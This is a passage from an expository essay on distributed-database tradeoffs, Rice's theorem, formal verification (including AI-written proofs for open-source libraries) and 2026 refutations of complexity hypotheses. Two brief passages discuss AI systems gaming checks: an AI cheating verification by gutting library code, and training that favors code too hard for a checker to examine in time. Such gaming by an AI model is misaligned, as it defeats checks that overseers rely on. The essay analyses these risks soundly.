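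Brewer also pointed out that a consistent database tends to preserve rules its designers never wrote down, for instance that no two customers have the same account number. Designers who let copies diverge have to list every such rule that a partition might break and plan how to repair the damage. Brewer thought this difficult and prone to error.

### Delay

Many databases give up consistency even when the network is working. *Consistency Tradeoffs in Modern Distributed Database System Design* (Abadi, 2012) argues that they do this to reduce delay, and that delay influenced several well-known databases more directly than the CAP theorem did. To stay consistent, computers in different places have to communicate before they answer, and the speed of light means that a round trip between computers a thousand miles apart takes at least ten milliseconds. Abadi summarized the tradeoffs as PACELC: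 if there is a **P**artition, the system must choose between **A**vailability and **C**onsistency; **E**lse, it must choose between low **L**atency (short delays) and **C**onsistency.

Kleppmann collected theorems that show how much delay each kind of consistency requires. Under linearizability, both reads and writes must take longer as the network delay grows. A weaker condition, sequential consistency, requires all the servers to agree on one order of events but lets them lag behind real time. The read time *r* and write time *w* must then satisfy *r* + *w* ≥ *d*, where *d* is the network delay. If *d* is 50 milliseconds, reads can be instant if writes take at least 50, or the reverse. Under causal consistency, nobody sees an effect without its cause, such as a reply without the message it answers. Causal consistency is the strongest condition that lets a server handle both reads and writes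 without waiting for the network.

Kleppmann also objected to the theorem's definitions. Since availability has no time limit, a service that takes a week to respond counts as available. A service that is up almost all the time counts as unavailable if even one customer can't make changes because they can't reach its main server. The proof also needs partitions that may last forever. If every partition ends, the Denver server can wait for the link to come back and then give the correct balance, which satisfies the definitions of both consistency and availability. If a partition never ends, the servers can't even provide eventual consistency, the weaker guarantee that all copies match in the end. So the original theorem doesn't show that eventual consistency is easier to combine with availability, though most people cite it for that claim.

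Kleppmann found a version of the theorem that requires servers to respond even if the partition never ends, so they can't wait for the link to come back. Consistency is required only in cases where every message gets through. Under these conditions, a service can guarantee that its copies will eventually match, but not that reads will be current. Kleppmann did not find this result very interesting, and preferred to measure availability as the share of requests that a service answers within a limit such as 500 milliseconds.

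These objections are correct, but they only slightly weaken the basic argument. If a server must answer within half a second and an update takes longer than that to arrive, the server has to answer without the update, whether the connection is cut or only slow. Brewer similarly argued in 2012 that a partition is, in practice, a missed time limit, after which a program must either cancel the operation or risk inconsistency.

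### Amazon's shopping carts

Amazon wanted customers to be able to add things to their carts even while tornados were destroying its data centers. *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007), on the blog All Things Distributed, describes Dynamo, the database Amazon built for this. In a common setup, Dynamo keeps copies of each cart on three computers, and waits for two of them to confirm a write and two to answer a read. At least one computer takes part in both, so a read should find the latest write. But when some of the three are out of reach, Dynamo uses other computers in their place, and a read may miss the latest write.

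Dynamo therefore stores, with each version of a cart, a list of the computers that have changed it and how often. Suppose computer X has changed a cart twice. Computer Y then makes one change, while Z, which hasn't received Y's change, makes a different one. The two lists are (X2, Y1) and (X2, Z1). Neither contains the other, so Dynamo can't treat either version as an update of the other. It keeps both and returns them the next time the shopping-cart program reads the cart.

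That program merges them by keeping every item that appears in either. If a customer deleted a lamp on one side of a partition and added a pen on the other, the merged cart contains both the pen and the lamp. Amazon accepted this because a lost item would be worse than an unwanted one. (Marc Shapiro and colleagues later designed data structures that record deletions separately, so that the lamp stays deleted.)

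In one 24-hour period, 99.94% of the cart program's requests returned a single version of the cart. Most conflicts came from many programs, usually automated ones, changing the same cart at once, not from failures. Over about two years, applications got a successful answer to 99.9995% of their requests, and Amazon lost no data.

Dynamo's engineers told the programmers of each application that they were responsible for merging conflicting versions. The engineers reported that this was fairly easy for older Amazon programs, which already had to cope with inconsistent data, but that new ones needed some analysis first. Programmers who didn't want to write a merging rule could let Dynamo keep the version with the latest timestamp, in which case the other change was lost.

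### Google's private network

Google's database Spanner stays consistent instead. It uses Paxos, so during a partition only a side with a majority of the copies can make changes. In 2017 Brewer, by then a vice president at Google, reported that Spanner's availability inside the company was better than 99.999%, or less than about five minutes of downtime a year. He had not worked on Spanner but admitted to a bias in its favor.

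The figure is so high mainly because Google made partitions rare. Spanner's traffic between data centers runs only on Google's own network, and each data center typically has at least three independent fiber connections to it. Engineers change the network gradually so that a faulty change breaks only some of the paths. Network problems caused 7.6% of Spanner's incidents, while user mistakes, such as overloading the system, caused 52.5%. The two largest outages came from software bugs.

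Brewer called Spanner "effectively CA", meaning that its users can assume both consistency and availability. The theorem still applies to Spanner, which refused requests during some partitions. This doesn't contradict Brewer's description, because Spanner was never guaranteed to be available 100% of the time. Few users notice the shortfall, since those cut off from Spanner by a partition have often lost their other connections too.

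Very high availability can mislead people. Chubby, an older consistent system at Google, failed so rarely that in 2009 the company's engineers began shutting it down occasionally to check which other services depended on it.

The availability figures for Dynamo and Spanner are similar, although they are ten years apart and measure slightly different things. Amazon achieved this availability on ordinary hardware by letting copies of the data differ. Google had to pay for a global network, and Spanner's users wait longer for each change.

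Some of Google's own programmers thought consistency was worth slower writes. Samwel, Handy and colleagues (2013), in *F1*, describe a database that they built on top of Spanner for Google's advertising business, in which they reduced the delay by organizing the data carefully. Google had plenty of experience with databases that had weaker consistency, and they complained that its developers spent much of their time writing complicated code to deal with out-of-date data. They called designing applications around such anomalies "very error-prone, time-consuming, and ultimately not worth the performance gains". A consistent database spared each team from having to solve the problem itself.

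### What the advertising left out

Amazon's programmers knew what Dynamo didn't guarantee, but customers who buy a database have to rely on the vendor's description. In 2018, Abadi complained in a post on the blog DBMS Musings, *NewSQL database systems are failing to guarantee consistency, and I blame Spanner*, that newer products didn't provide what their vendors described.

Kyle Kingsbury's consultancy Jepsen has checked such descriptions of more than two dozen systems since 2013. A typical test runs a small cluster, sends it random transactions, and cuts network links or kills programs while the transactions run. Software then searches the recorded results for combinations that the promised kind of consistency forbids. For example, Kingsbury's report *VoltDB 6.3* (2016) showed that a database sold as strictly consistent could return old data and lose updates. VoltDB, which had paid for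 the test, fixed the problems in the next version.

MariaDB promised "no lost transactions" for Galera Cluster, a version of its database that keeps copies on several computers. Kingsbury (2026) found in *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* that it lost them in two ways. MariaDB recommended a setting under which the computers confirm a transaction before saving it to disk, reasoning that any computer could recover the data from another. When all the computers crashed at about the same time, confirmed transactions were lost. A safer setting made this much rarer, but a combination of crashes and partitions still destroyed confirmed data once every few hours of testing. In one run, the database lost all 25 entries in a list.

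The CAP theorem doesn't make these losses unavoidable, since a database can refuse requests during a partition without losing writes it has already confirmed. The theorem is even less of an excuse for the errors Kingsbury found when the network and computers were working normally. Every few minutes, a transaction missed the effects of another that had already finished. The cluster also allowed lost updates. At a bank, for example, two programs could each read a balance of $100, add a $50 deposit, and write back $150, losing one of the deposits.

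None of the four problems had a fix when Kingsbury published the report. Jepsen chooses which products to test, so its results don't show how common such faults are, but it has found them in new and large products too. In 2025 Jepsen found that Amazon's hosted version of the PostgreSQL database gave a slightly weaker guarantee than PostgreSQL normally does, again in healthy clusters. In late 2026 Jepsen reported 96 issues in ParticleDB, a database built "for and with AI". Its maker fixed most of them while working with Jepsen.

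Kingsbury had trouble finding out what Galera Cluster was supposed to guarantee. The only statement was on a page of tips for converting to Galera, under the heading "Transaction size", and it described stronger guarantees than Galera provided in the tests. Many programmers use standard libraries that read a value, change it and write it back, which Kingsbury warns is probably unsafe on this database. They would have to add their own protection against lost updates, but this was not included in MariaDB's list of known limitations.

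## Checking programs despite Rice's theorem

Kingsbury's tests caught databases losing data, but a program that passes such tests may still fail, because no tester can try every input and every order of events. A better tool would read a program and report whether it can ever go wrong. Programmers use many such tools, although two theorems show that none can be perfect.

Alan Turing proved the first of these theorems in 1936. It concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. This can be very hard even for a short program. For example, a few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers with *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ, where *n* is greater than 2, and stop if they find some. Pierre de Fermat claimed in 1637 that there are none, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. A program that solved the halting problem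 could have settled Fermat's claim without any new mathematics, by determining whether the search ever stops.

Suppose someone has written such a program, called *halts*. Given the text of any program *p* and any input *x*, it always reports correctly whether *p* stops on *x*. A program's text can itself serve as an input, so we can write this:

```
trouble(p):
    if halts(p, p) then loop forever
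    otherwise stop
```

When *trouble* runs on its own text, it loops forever if *halts* reports that it will stop, and it stops if *halts* reports that it will loop forever. The report is wrong either way, so *halts* can't exist.

### From halting to everything else

In his 1951 doctoral thesis, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs compute. By Rice's theorem, a property of programs is undecidable if it meets two conditions. First, it depends only on a program's results, so two programs that always give the same results either both have it or both lack it. Second, it is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't.

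The proof turns a checker for any such property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a checker can always tell whether a program doubles the number it receives. To find out whether some program *a* stops on input *i*, we write a new program:

```
t(n):
    run a on i and ignore the result
    return 2 × n
```

If *a* stops on *i*, then *t* doubles every number. Otherwise, *t* never gets to its last line and doubles nothing. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on *t* to determine whether *a* stops on *i*, but Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case.

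The same proof works for properties other than doubling. We replace the last line with a program that has the property. If a program that never stops already has the property, we instead use a program that lacks it and reverse the verdict. The proof also works for actions. If *t* runs *a* in a sealed-off simulation and then deletes the user's files, a perfect detector of file-deleting programs would also solve the halting problem.

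Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. A checker can easily tell whether a program contains a delete command or has fewer than a hundred lines. It can also tell whether a program stops within a thousand steps by running it for that long. The theorem doesn't cover this question either, because a fast program and a slow one may compute the same results.

Both theorems assume unlimited memory, which no computer has. A machine with limited memory has finitely many states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat the same loop forever. In principle, a checker could therefore decide whether a program halts by running it until it either halts or repeats a state. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Engineers use model checking to search all the states of small circuits and protocols, but most software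 has too many states for this and needs other methods.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is sound and complete, always answers, and works on every program. Each method below keeps soundness, at least for the property it checks, and gives up one of the other three requirements.

### Answering "don't know"

In 1977 Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a general method for analyzing programs by approximation. Instead of following exact values, the analyzer keeps, for example, a range that is certain to contain every value a variable can take. Consider this program, in which the danger is a division by zero:

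```
x = a whole number from −10 to 10, typed by the user
y = x × x
z = 100 / (y + 1)
```

The program is safe because *y* is a square and can't be negative, so *y* + 1 is at least 1. A simple range analyzer still rejects it, because its multiplication rule doesn't account for the two factors being the same number. Two numbers between −10 and 10 have a product between −100 and 100, so the analyzer puts *y* + 1 between −99 and 101. That range includes 0, so the analyzer warns of a possible division by zero.

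With an added rule for squares, the analyzer would approve this program but still reject one with *y* = *x* × *x* − *x*, which is also never negative when *x* is a whole number. More rules would cover more cases, but by Rice's theorem any sound analyzer that always answers must reject some safe programs.

Loops need a further approximation. If a counter starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 to it while it is below 1,000, the analyzer could work through the ranges 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and so on, but for some loops this would never end. The Cousots' solution was to extend the range after a pass or two to "0 or more", which is certain to contain every value of the counter, and then use the loop's condition to narrow it to "0 to 1,000".

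The Cousots and their colleagues in Paris built Astrée, an analyzer for the software that controls aircraft. In 2003 it proved that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C code, could not divide by zero, read outside an array or commit certain other errors while running. The proof didn't show that the program would fly the plane correctly. The team had spent years reducing false alarms. On one program, they cut them from more than a thousand to about a dozen by adding kinds of approximation suited to the mathematics of flight control. They also designed Astrée only for code that never requests extra memory while running and has no functions that call themselves, which is how engineers write flight software anyway.

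### Languages that admit fewer programs

A language can also require every program to pass a check before it runs. Most programmers know this from type systems, which give each expression a type, such as "number" or "text", and reject any program that mixes them improperly. The language OCaml, for example, rejects

```
1 + (if 2 > 1 then 5 else "five")
```

because one branch is a number and the other is text. The program would always have produced 6. This loss of completeness rarely bothers anyone, because the programmer can write the same calculation in a form that passes. Rice's theorem is about judging every possible program, but a programmer usually needs just one acceptable program for each task.

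Some languages guarantee halting in the same way. Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, points out that a program must stop if every loop in it repeats a fixed number of times. Linux applies a similar rule to small programs that users load into its kernel, the core of the operating system. A checker rejects any program that it can't show will finish.

These languages are less general. No language in which every program halts can express its own interpreter, a program that runs any program written in that language. If it could, someone could write a program *d* that takes the text of a program *p*, computes the number *p* returns when given its own text, and adds 1. Given its own text, *d* would have to return its own result plus 1, which is impossible.

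The guarantee that a program halts may also be less useful than it seems, because someone who asks whether a program halts usually wants to know whether it will finish soon. A program with ten nested loops, each repeating a thousand times, halts only after 10³⁰ steps. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 30 trillion years.

### Asking the author for a proof

A programmer can supply a proof that a program is safe, so that the checker only has to verify the proof. George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed this in 1996 and called it proof-carrying code. They tried it on packet filters, small programs that select the network messages a user wants. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, where a faulty one could crash the whole machine. Whoever writes a filter attaches a proof that it accesses only the memory it is allowed to use, and the kernel checks the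 proof before running the filter.

Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, because each line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The check doesn't depend on trusting the author. If someone alters the filter in transit, either the proof no longer matches the filter and the kernel rejects it, or the proof still matches and the altered filter is safe too. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the kernel may reject every program that arrives without a valid proof, including some that are safe. Some safe programs have no proof in the chosen system of logic, for reasons that go back to Kurt Gödel.

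The best-known program with a proof of this kind is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney proved that its C code does what a separate mathematical specification requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) counts 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. CompCert, a verified program that translates C into machine code, needed less proof for its size. Its proofs are eight times as long as the program, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

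At that price, few developers verified anything, and the proofs did not exclude every fault. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and the translation from C to machine code were correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that both seL4 and CompCert had bugs, although experts had reviewed them thoroughly and built other verified systems on top of them.

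### Succeeding on most real programs

Other tools accept ordinary programs without proofs but fail on some of them. Byron Cook and colleagues at Microsoft built TERMINATOR to check whether device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as printers and keyboards, could get stuck in a loop and freeze the computer.

One way to prove that a loop ends is to find a quantity that falls on every pass and can't fall forever. Suppose a loop runs while *x* and *y* are both above zero. On each pass it either subtracts 1 from *y*, or subtracts 1 from *x* and sets *y* to any whole number the user types. The sum *x* + *y* doesn't work because it rises if the user types a large enough number. But *x* never rises, so it can fall only a limited number of times, and between those falls *y* can only count down, so the loop must end. TERMINATOR automatically searched for combinations of such quantities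 that would prove a loop ends. When it couldn't find one, it might report a possible infinite loop or search forever.

Lipton reports that the project was successful and suggests that halting may be decidable for most of the programs people care about. That is plausible for drivers, because driver programmers want their code to stop and tend to write loops that clearly end. A virus writer has the opposite interest and can choose a program that is hard to check. A sound tool will not approve that program, which is good enough for a user who is free to refuse it.

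### 123 libraries in a few weeks

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that proofs like seL4's would soon take little work to produce with AI. Language models make mistakes, but here that hardly matters, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use for jobs such as reading files or compressing data. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the startup Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

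Nobody wrote specifications for the purpose. The libraries already had fuzz tests, short programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. The project took 239 of these tests and combined each with its library into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. For each one, Claude proved that:

- for every input smaller than 64 megabytes,
- the program ends normally,
- without any memory error, such as reading past the end of a list, and without failing any check written into the test.

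Proving that these 239 programs end normally also settles the halting problem for them on these inputs. Testing could not have done this, because the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. The engineers can raise the limit, but they then have to repeat the proof.

The proofs are typically about 600,000 lines long, but nobody has to read them because a small program called the Rocq kernel checked them. According to Lim and colleagues, people still have to trust the statement of each theorem, the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, Rocq itself, and the computer it runs on. The models cover programs that do one thing at a time, with all their code in one file. The proofs don't directly cover the versions of the libraries that run on most servers and laptops, which don't use RISC-V processors. A week later, the security company Zellic published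 a similar proof for a program on the far more common x86 processors (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

When a library had a bug, no valid proof existed, so Claude repaired the code and proved the theorem for the repaired version. It found hundreds of bugs this way, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random tests seldom reach. Letting Claude change the code also gave it an easy way to cheat, because a library that does nothing never crashes. The engineers therefore penalized changes to the code, gave credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and audited every change. The method failed completely on some programs, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications it could not prove.

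### One call or two

The theorem for each library covers only what its fuzz test does. Lim and colleagues use a small invented library to show how much this can leave out. The library reads data in pieces. When a program asks for more bytes than remain, the library should return only the remaining bytes, but it mistakenly compares the request with the total size of the data.

The fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it. On a first read, the number of bytes remaining equals the total, so nothing goes wrong, and the test provably never crashes on any input under 64 megabytes. But if an ordinary program reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data, the second read runs from byte 40 to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, an error of this kind, let strangers read passwords from the memory of web servers.

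Calling the library "verified" would mislead its users, because it is still unsafe even though the proof is valid. Keles wants people to stop speaking of verified software and instead name the proved properties and the parts that everyone must trust. This matters more now that proofs take much less work. When verifying a kernel took twenty person-years, readers could assume that the property proved was not trivial.

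Lim and colleagues propose a better kind of test to verify. It reads its input as a list of library calls (open, read 40 bytes, read 40 more, close) and carries out any list that follows the library's rules of use. A proof about this test would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have published such tests for 29 libraries as challenges for others to prove. These tests are harder to verify than the originals because the proof must handle call sequences of any length and the effects of each call on memory.

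Someone also has to state the rules for using a library. Lim and colleagues had AI agents extract them from each library's code and documentation, then checked the resulting tests by hand. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) let agents write the proofs for part of a widely used compression library, but allowed only humans to approve the specifications.

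Some specifications already exist. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, another compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format. This is a much stronger result than proving that the library doesn't crash, and it was possible because engineers had agreed on the standard long before. For some other software, nobody knows how to write a specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, because engineers can define what the engine must do but have no formula for a good seat.

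## Hardness results and the assumptions they rest on

Rice's theorem is about questions that no program can answer in every case. For many other questions, an obvious program always gives the right answer but may take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* on/off switches can be set to obey a list of rules, each of which involves at most three switches. One rule might be "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". Anyone can check a proposed setting by reading down the list, but finding one that works may be much harder. A hundred switches have 2¹⁰⁰ settings, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

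NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. "Quick" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that a program can quickly translate any problem in NP into the rules about switches that make up a 3-SAT problem. A quick method for 3-SAT would therefore give a quick method for every problem in NP. A problem with this property is NP-hard, and if it is also in NP, it is NP-complete.

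Researchers have proved many other problems NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into them. For example, suppose a host wants to invite as many guests as possible, but no two who dislike each other. We can turn any list of switch rules into a guest list by creating one guest for each way of obeying each rule. The rule above gives us the guests "1 on", "2 off" and "5 on". Guests from the same rule dislike each other, and so do guests who stand for opposite positions of the same switch. With 50 rules, the host can invite 50 guests exactly when some setting of the switches obeys every rule. A program that always found the largest party quickly could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

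A host with 30 friends may still be able to solve the problem quickly, because NP-hardness is a worst-case result and this particular guest list may be an easy one. Even in the worst case, the theorem rules out a quick program only if P ≠ NP, the unproved assumption that some problems in NP have no quick method.

### Hard inputs that rarely turn up

In 1947 George Dantzig invented the simplex method for problems such as how much bread and cake a bakery should make with limited flour and oven time. Each limit rules out some plans. The remaining plans form a shape with flat sides, and one of its corners is a most profitable plan. The method moves from corner to corner, increasing the profit, until no neighboring corner is better.

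In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described distorted cubes on which Dantzig's simplex method visits every corner. For a production plan with 30 products, that is more than a billion corners. Yet companies had used the method for years on much larger problems, and it normally finished quickly.

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why in the early 2000s, with what they called smoothed analysis. They add a little random noise to an input, average the running time over the noise, and then look for the input with the highest average:

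smoothed time = max over *x* of the average of *T*(*x* + *σg*),

where *T* is the running time, *g* is random noise and *σ* is its size. If *σ* is zero, this is the ordinary worst case. For one version of the simplex method, they proved that the smoothed time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/*σ*. The bad cubes depend on exact numbers, and a small change in the price of flour spoils them. (Planning problems of this kind are not NP-hard. Other methods solve them quickly on every input.)

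3-SAT is NP-complete, but engineers who check chip designs routinely solve versions of it with millions of switches. They use programs called SAT solvers, which learn from failed guesses. Suppose the rules include "A is off or B is on", "A is off, B is off or C is on", and "B is off or C is off". If the solver guesses that A is on, the first rule forces B on and the second forces C on, which breaks the third. The solver then adds the rule "A is off" and skips every remaining combination in which A is on. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up and is now "a starting point to try other approaches".

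Nobody fully understands why SAT solvers do so well on industrial problems, and they still fail on some small ones. A standard solver can take impractically long to prove that 20 pigeons don't fit into 19 holes with one pigeon per hole, even though the problem has only 380 true-or-false variables.

Worst cases matter when an attacker or a training process selects for them. An attacker who wants to crash a website may send the requests that it handles most slowly. Training an AI system can also favor hard cases, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a company rewards a system for code in which an automatic checker finds no fault within a minute. Code that takes the checker too long earns the same reward as good code, so training may favor code that is hard to check. The checker's record on code by human programmers would then be a poor guide to how well it checks the system's code. The company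 could avoid this by rewarding only code that the checker approves within the minute.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, but this doesn't tell us how slow the best algorithm must be. Before October 2026, the record was about 1.307ⁿ steps for n true/false variables, according to the problem list *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. At a billion steps a second, that is about seven minutes for 100 variables and six million years for 200.

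In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the base of 1.307 can't be lowered past some limit above 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that for some constant *c* > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2ᶜⁿ steps. A stronger version, SETH, implies that as the rules mention more switches, the best possible base approaches 2, so that no method is much better than trying every combination.

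Beame (2024) told students in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that such a hypothesis seemed reasonable because researchers had tried for 50 years and barely improved on brute force. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

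AI systems disproved both hypotheses ten years later. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Both came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Impagliazzo and Paturi would help to study OpenAI's proof. Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes at most

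2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*))

steps, where *C* is a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the number of steps eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every *c* > 0.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates a slightly slower version of the algorithm with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". The algorithm counts the five settings that obey both rules. If the rules had no switch in common, it could count the settings for each rule separately and multiply, which saves a huge amount of work when there are many switches. It can't do that directly here because both rules mention switch 2.

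The algorithm treats "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, and turns each rule into a formula that equals 1 if a setting obeys the rule and 0 if not. Multiplying the formulas together and adding up the results over all settings gives the number of solutions. The algorithm then replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − *T*) × switch 2 + *T* × switch 3. At *T* = 0 the puzzle is unchanged. At *T* = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts with 3 and 1 solutions, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. As *T* varies, the total follows a straight line with slope −2, so at *T* = 0 it is 3 + 2 = 5. Bigger puzzles give curves instead of lines, so the algorithm has to compute the total at several values of *T*.

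The new bound is below exponential but far above polynomial. For a million switches, with *C* generously set to 1, the numbers of steps compare as follows:

| Number of steps | Digits in that number |
|---|---|
| 2ⁿ (trying every setting) | 301,030 |
| New bound with *C* = 1 | about 213,000 |
| 1.307ⁿ (the earlier record) | about 116,000 |
| *n*³ (a polynomial) | 19 |

At this size, the earlier algorithm has the better guarantee. Even with *C* = 1, the new one overtakes it only at around 10⁷⁹ switches, and the *C* in OpenAI's proof is much larger. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless the switches and rules total at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, more than any computer could store. Simpler refutations followed, including one that Cook (2026) reported a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

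### What lost its support

Researchers had proved many results of the form "if ETH is true, then X". These results no longer give any reason to believe X, and in some cases X is now known to be false. For example, ETH implied that the host's problem, usually called Independent Set, takes exponential time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the new algorithms, combined with an older translation, solve it in less than exponential time.

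In other cases X may still be true. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one text into another, and the textbook method for computing it takes about *n*² steps for texts of *n* letters. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk had proved that if SETH is true, no method can do it in *n*¹·⁹⁹ steps. Researchers now have one less reason to stop looking for such a method.

The new algorithms don't help with some NP-complete problems. One example is the Traveling Salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of *n* cities. Fortnow points out that the best algorithm still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

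Many of the lost results can be replaced by slightly weaker ones. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) went back to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*⁰·⁹⁹) steps, or with any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this. For example, ETH ruled out finding a round trip that visits every town once, on a map whose roads never cross, with any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √*n*. The older hypothesis still rules out doing so in 2^(*n*⁰·⁴⁹) steps. Brunner and colleagues also proposed fallbacks in case this hypothesis fails too.

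Two other popular assumptions failed in the same month, one about 3SUM and a similar one about shortest paths in networks. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero. Experts believed that no method could improve on *n*² steps by a fixed power of *n*, but Anthropic's AI found one that takes about *n*¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps. For a list of a billion numbers, that would save less than 2% of the work.

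Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) is a two-year-old draft about why people believed hardness assumptions such as the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The main reason was that many people had tried to find faster algorithms and failed. For P ≠ NP, Gasarch found it more compelling that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. He knew of no comparable reason for the other assumptions. Since October 2026, failed attempts by human researchers have been weaker evidence for all these assumptions, including P ≠ NP, which rests partly on them.

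NP-hardness proofs don't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so they hold whether or not it is true. But the conclusion that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm depends on P ≠ NP, which is unproved. Researchers would prefer hardness results that need no unproved assumption, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) notes that strong results of this kind for general computation are far beyond current techniques. Some limits on filtering the inputs and outputs of AI systems are also conditional, because they assume that certain cryptography is secure.

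The FLP theorem, Rice's theorem and Arrow's theorem depend on no such assumption. No new algorithm can refute them, however clever it is.

### Checking neural networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete. These networks consist of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A few such neurons can compute whether a 3-SAT clause is satisfied. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Katz and colleagues used extra neurons to force each input close to 0 or 1. An algorithm that could always quickly determine whether such a network can produce a certain output would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

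The same researchers still built a checker and tested it on an experimental system for preventing collisions between drones, made up of networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. They proved, for example, that one network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed.

If we know which neurons output zero, the rest of the network is linear, and the simplex method can check it. But each neuron can either output zero or not, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The checker avoided most of them because it usually had to try both possibilities for only a small share of the neurons.

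Later verifiers first calculate a range for each neuron's output, much as Astrée does for the variables in flight software, and split the problem into cases only where the ranges are too wide. By 2025 one of the best, α,β-CROWN, could handle some networks with millions of parameters (adjustable numbers), while large language models have billions or more. It typically proved that small changes to an image can't change the label a network gives it.

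The theorem is about the hardest networks, so these successes don't contradict it. Engineers can also avoid those networks by training ones that are easy to verify. But a verifier can only check a property that is written as exact limits on the network's inputs and outputs. Engineers can write such limits for a collision warning, but nobody knows how to for honesty.

### Learning from a partial description

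Hardness results can also show which learning problems to work on. A learner usually starts with a list of hypotheses and assumes that one of them completely describes its environment. That assumption is doubtful if the environment contains people or other AI systems as complicated as the learner. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, cite a suggestion that fast learning methods for this situation are crucial for solving AI alignment, and describe their work as a small step in that direction.

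In an ordinary bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines and learns from the results which pays best. In a *robust* bandit problem, each hypothesis only partly describes the results. For example, a hypothesis might specify that a courier delivers ten parcels a day on average, but not how many arrive in the morning, and an adversary can change that number every day. The learner's regret is the total reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis, but not the adversary's choices, minus the total reward it received.

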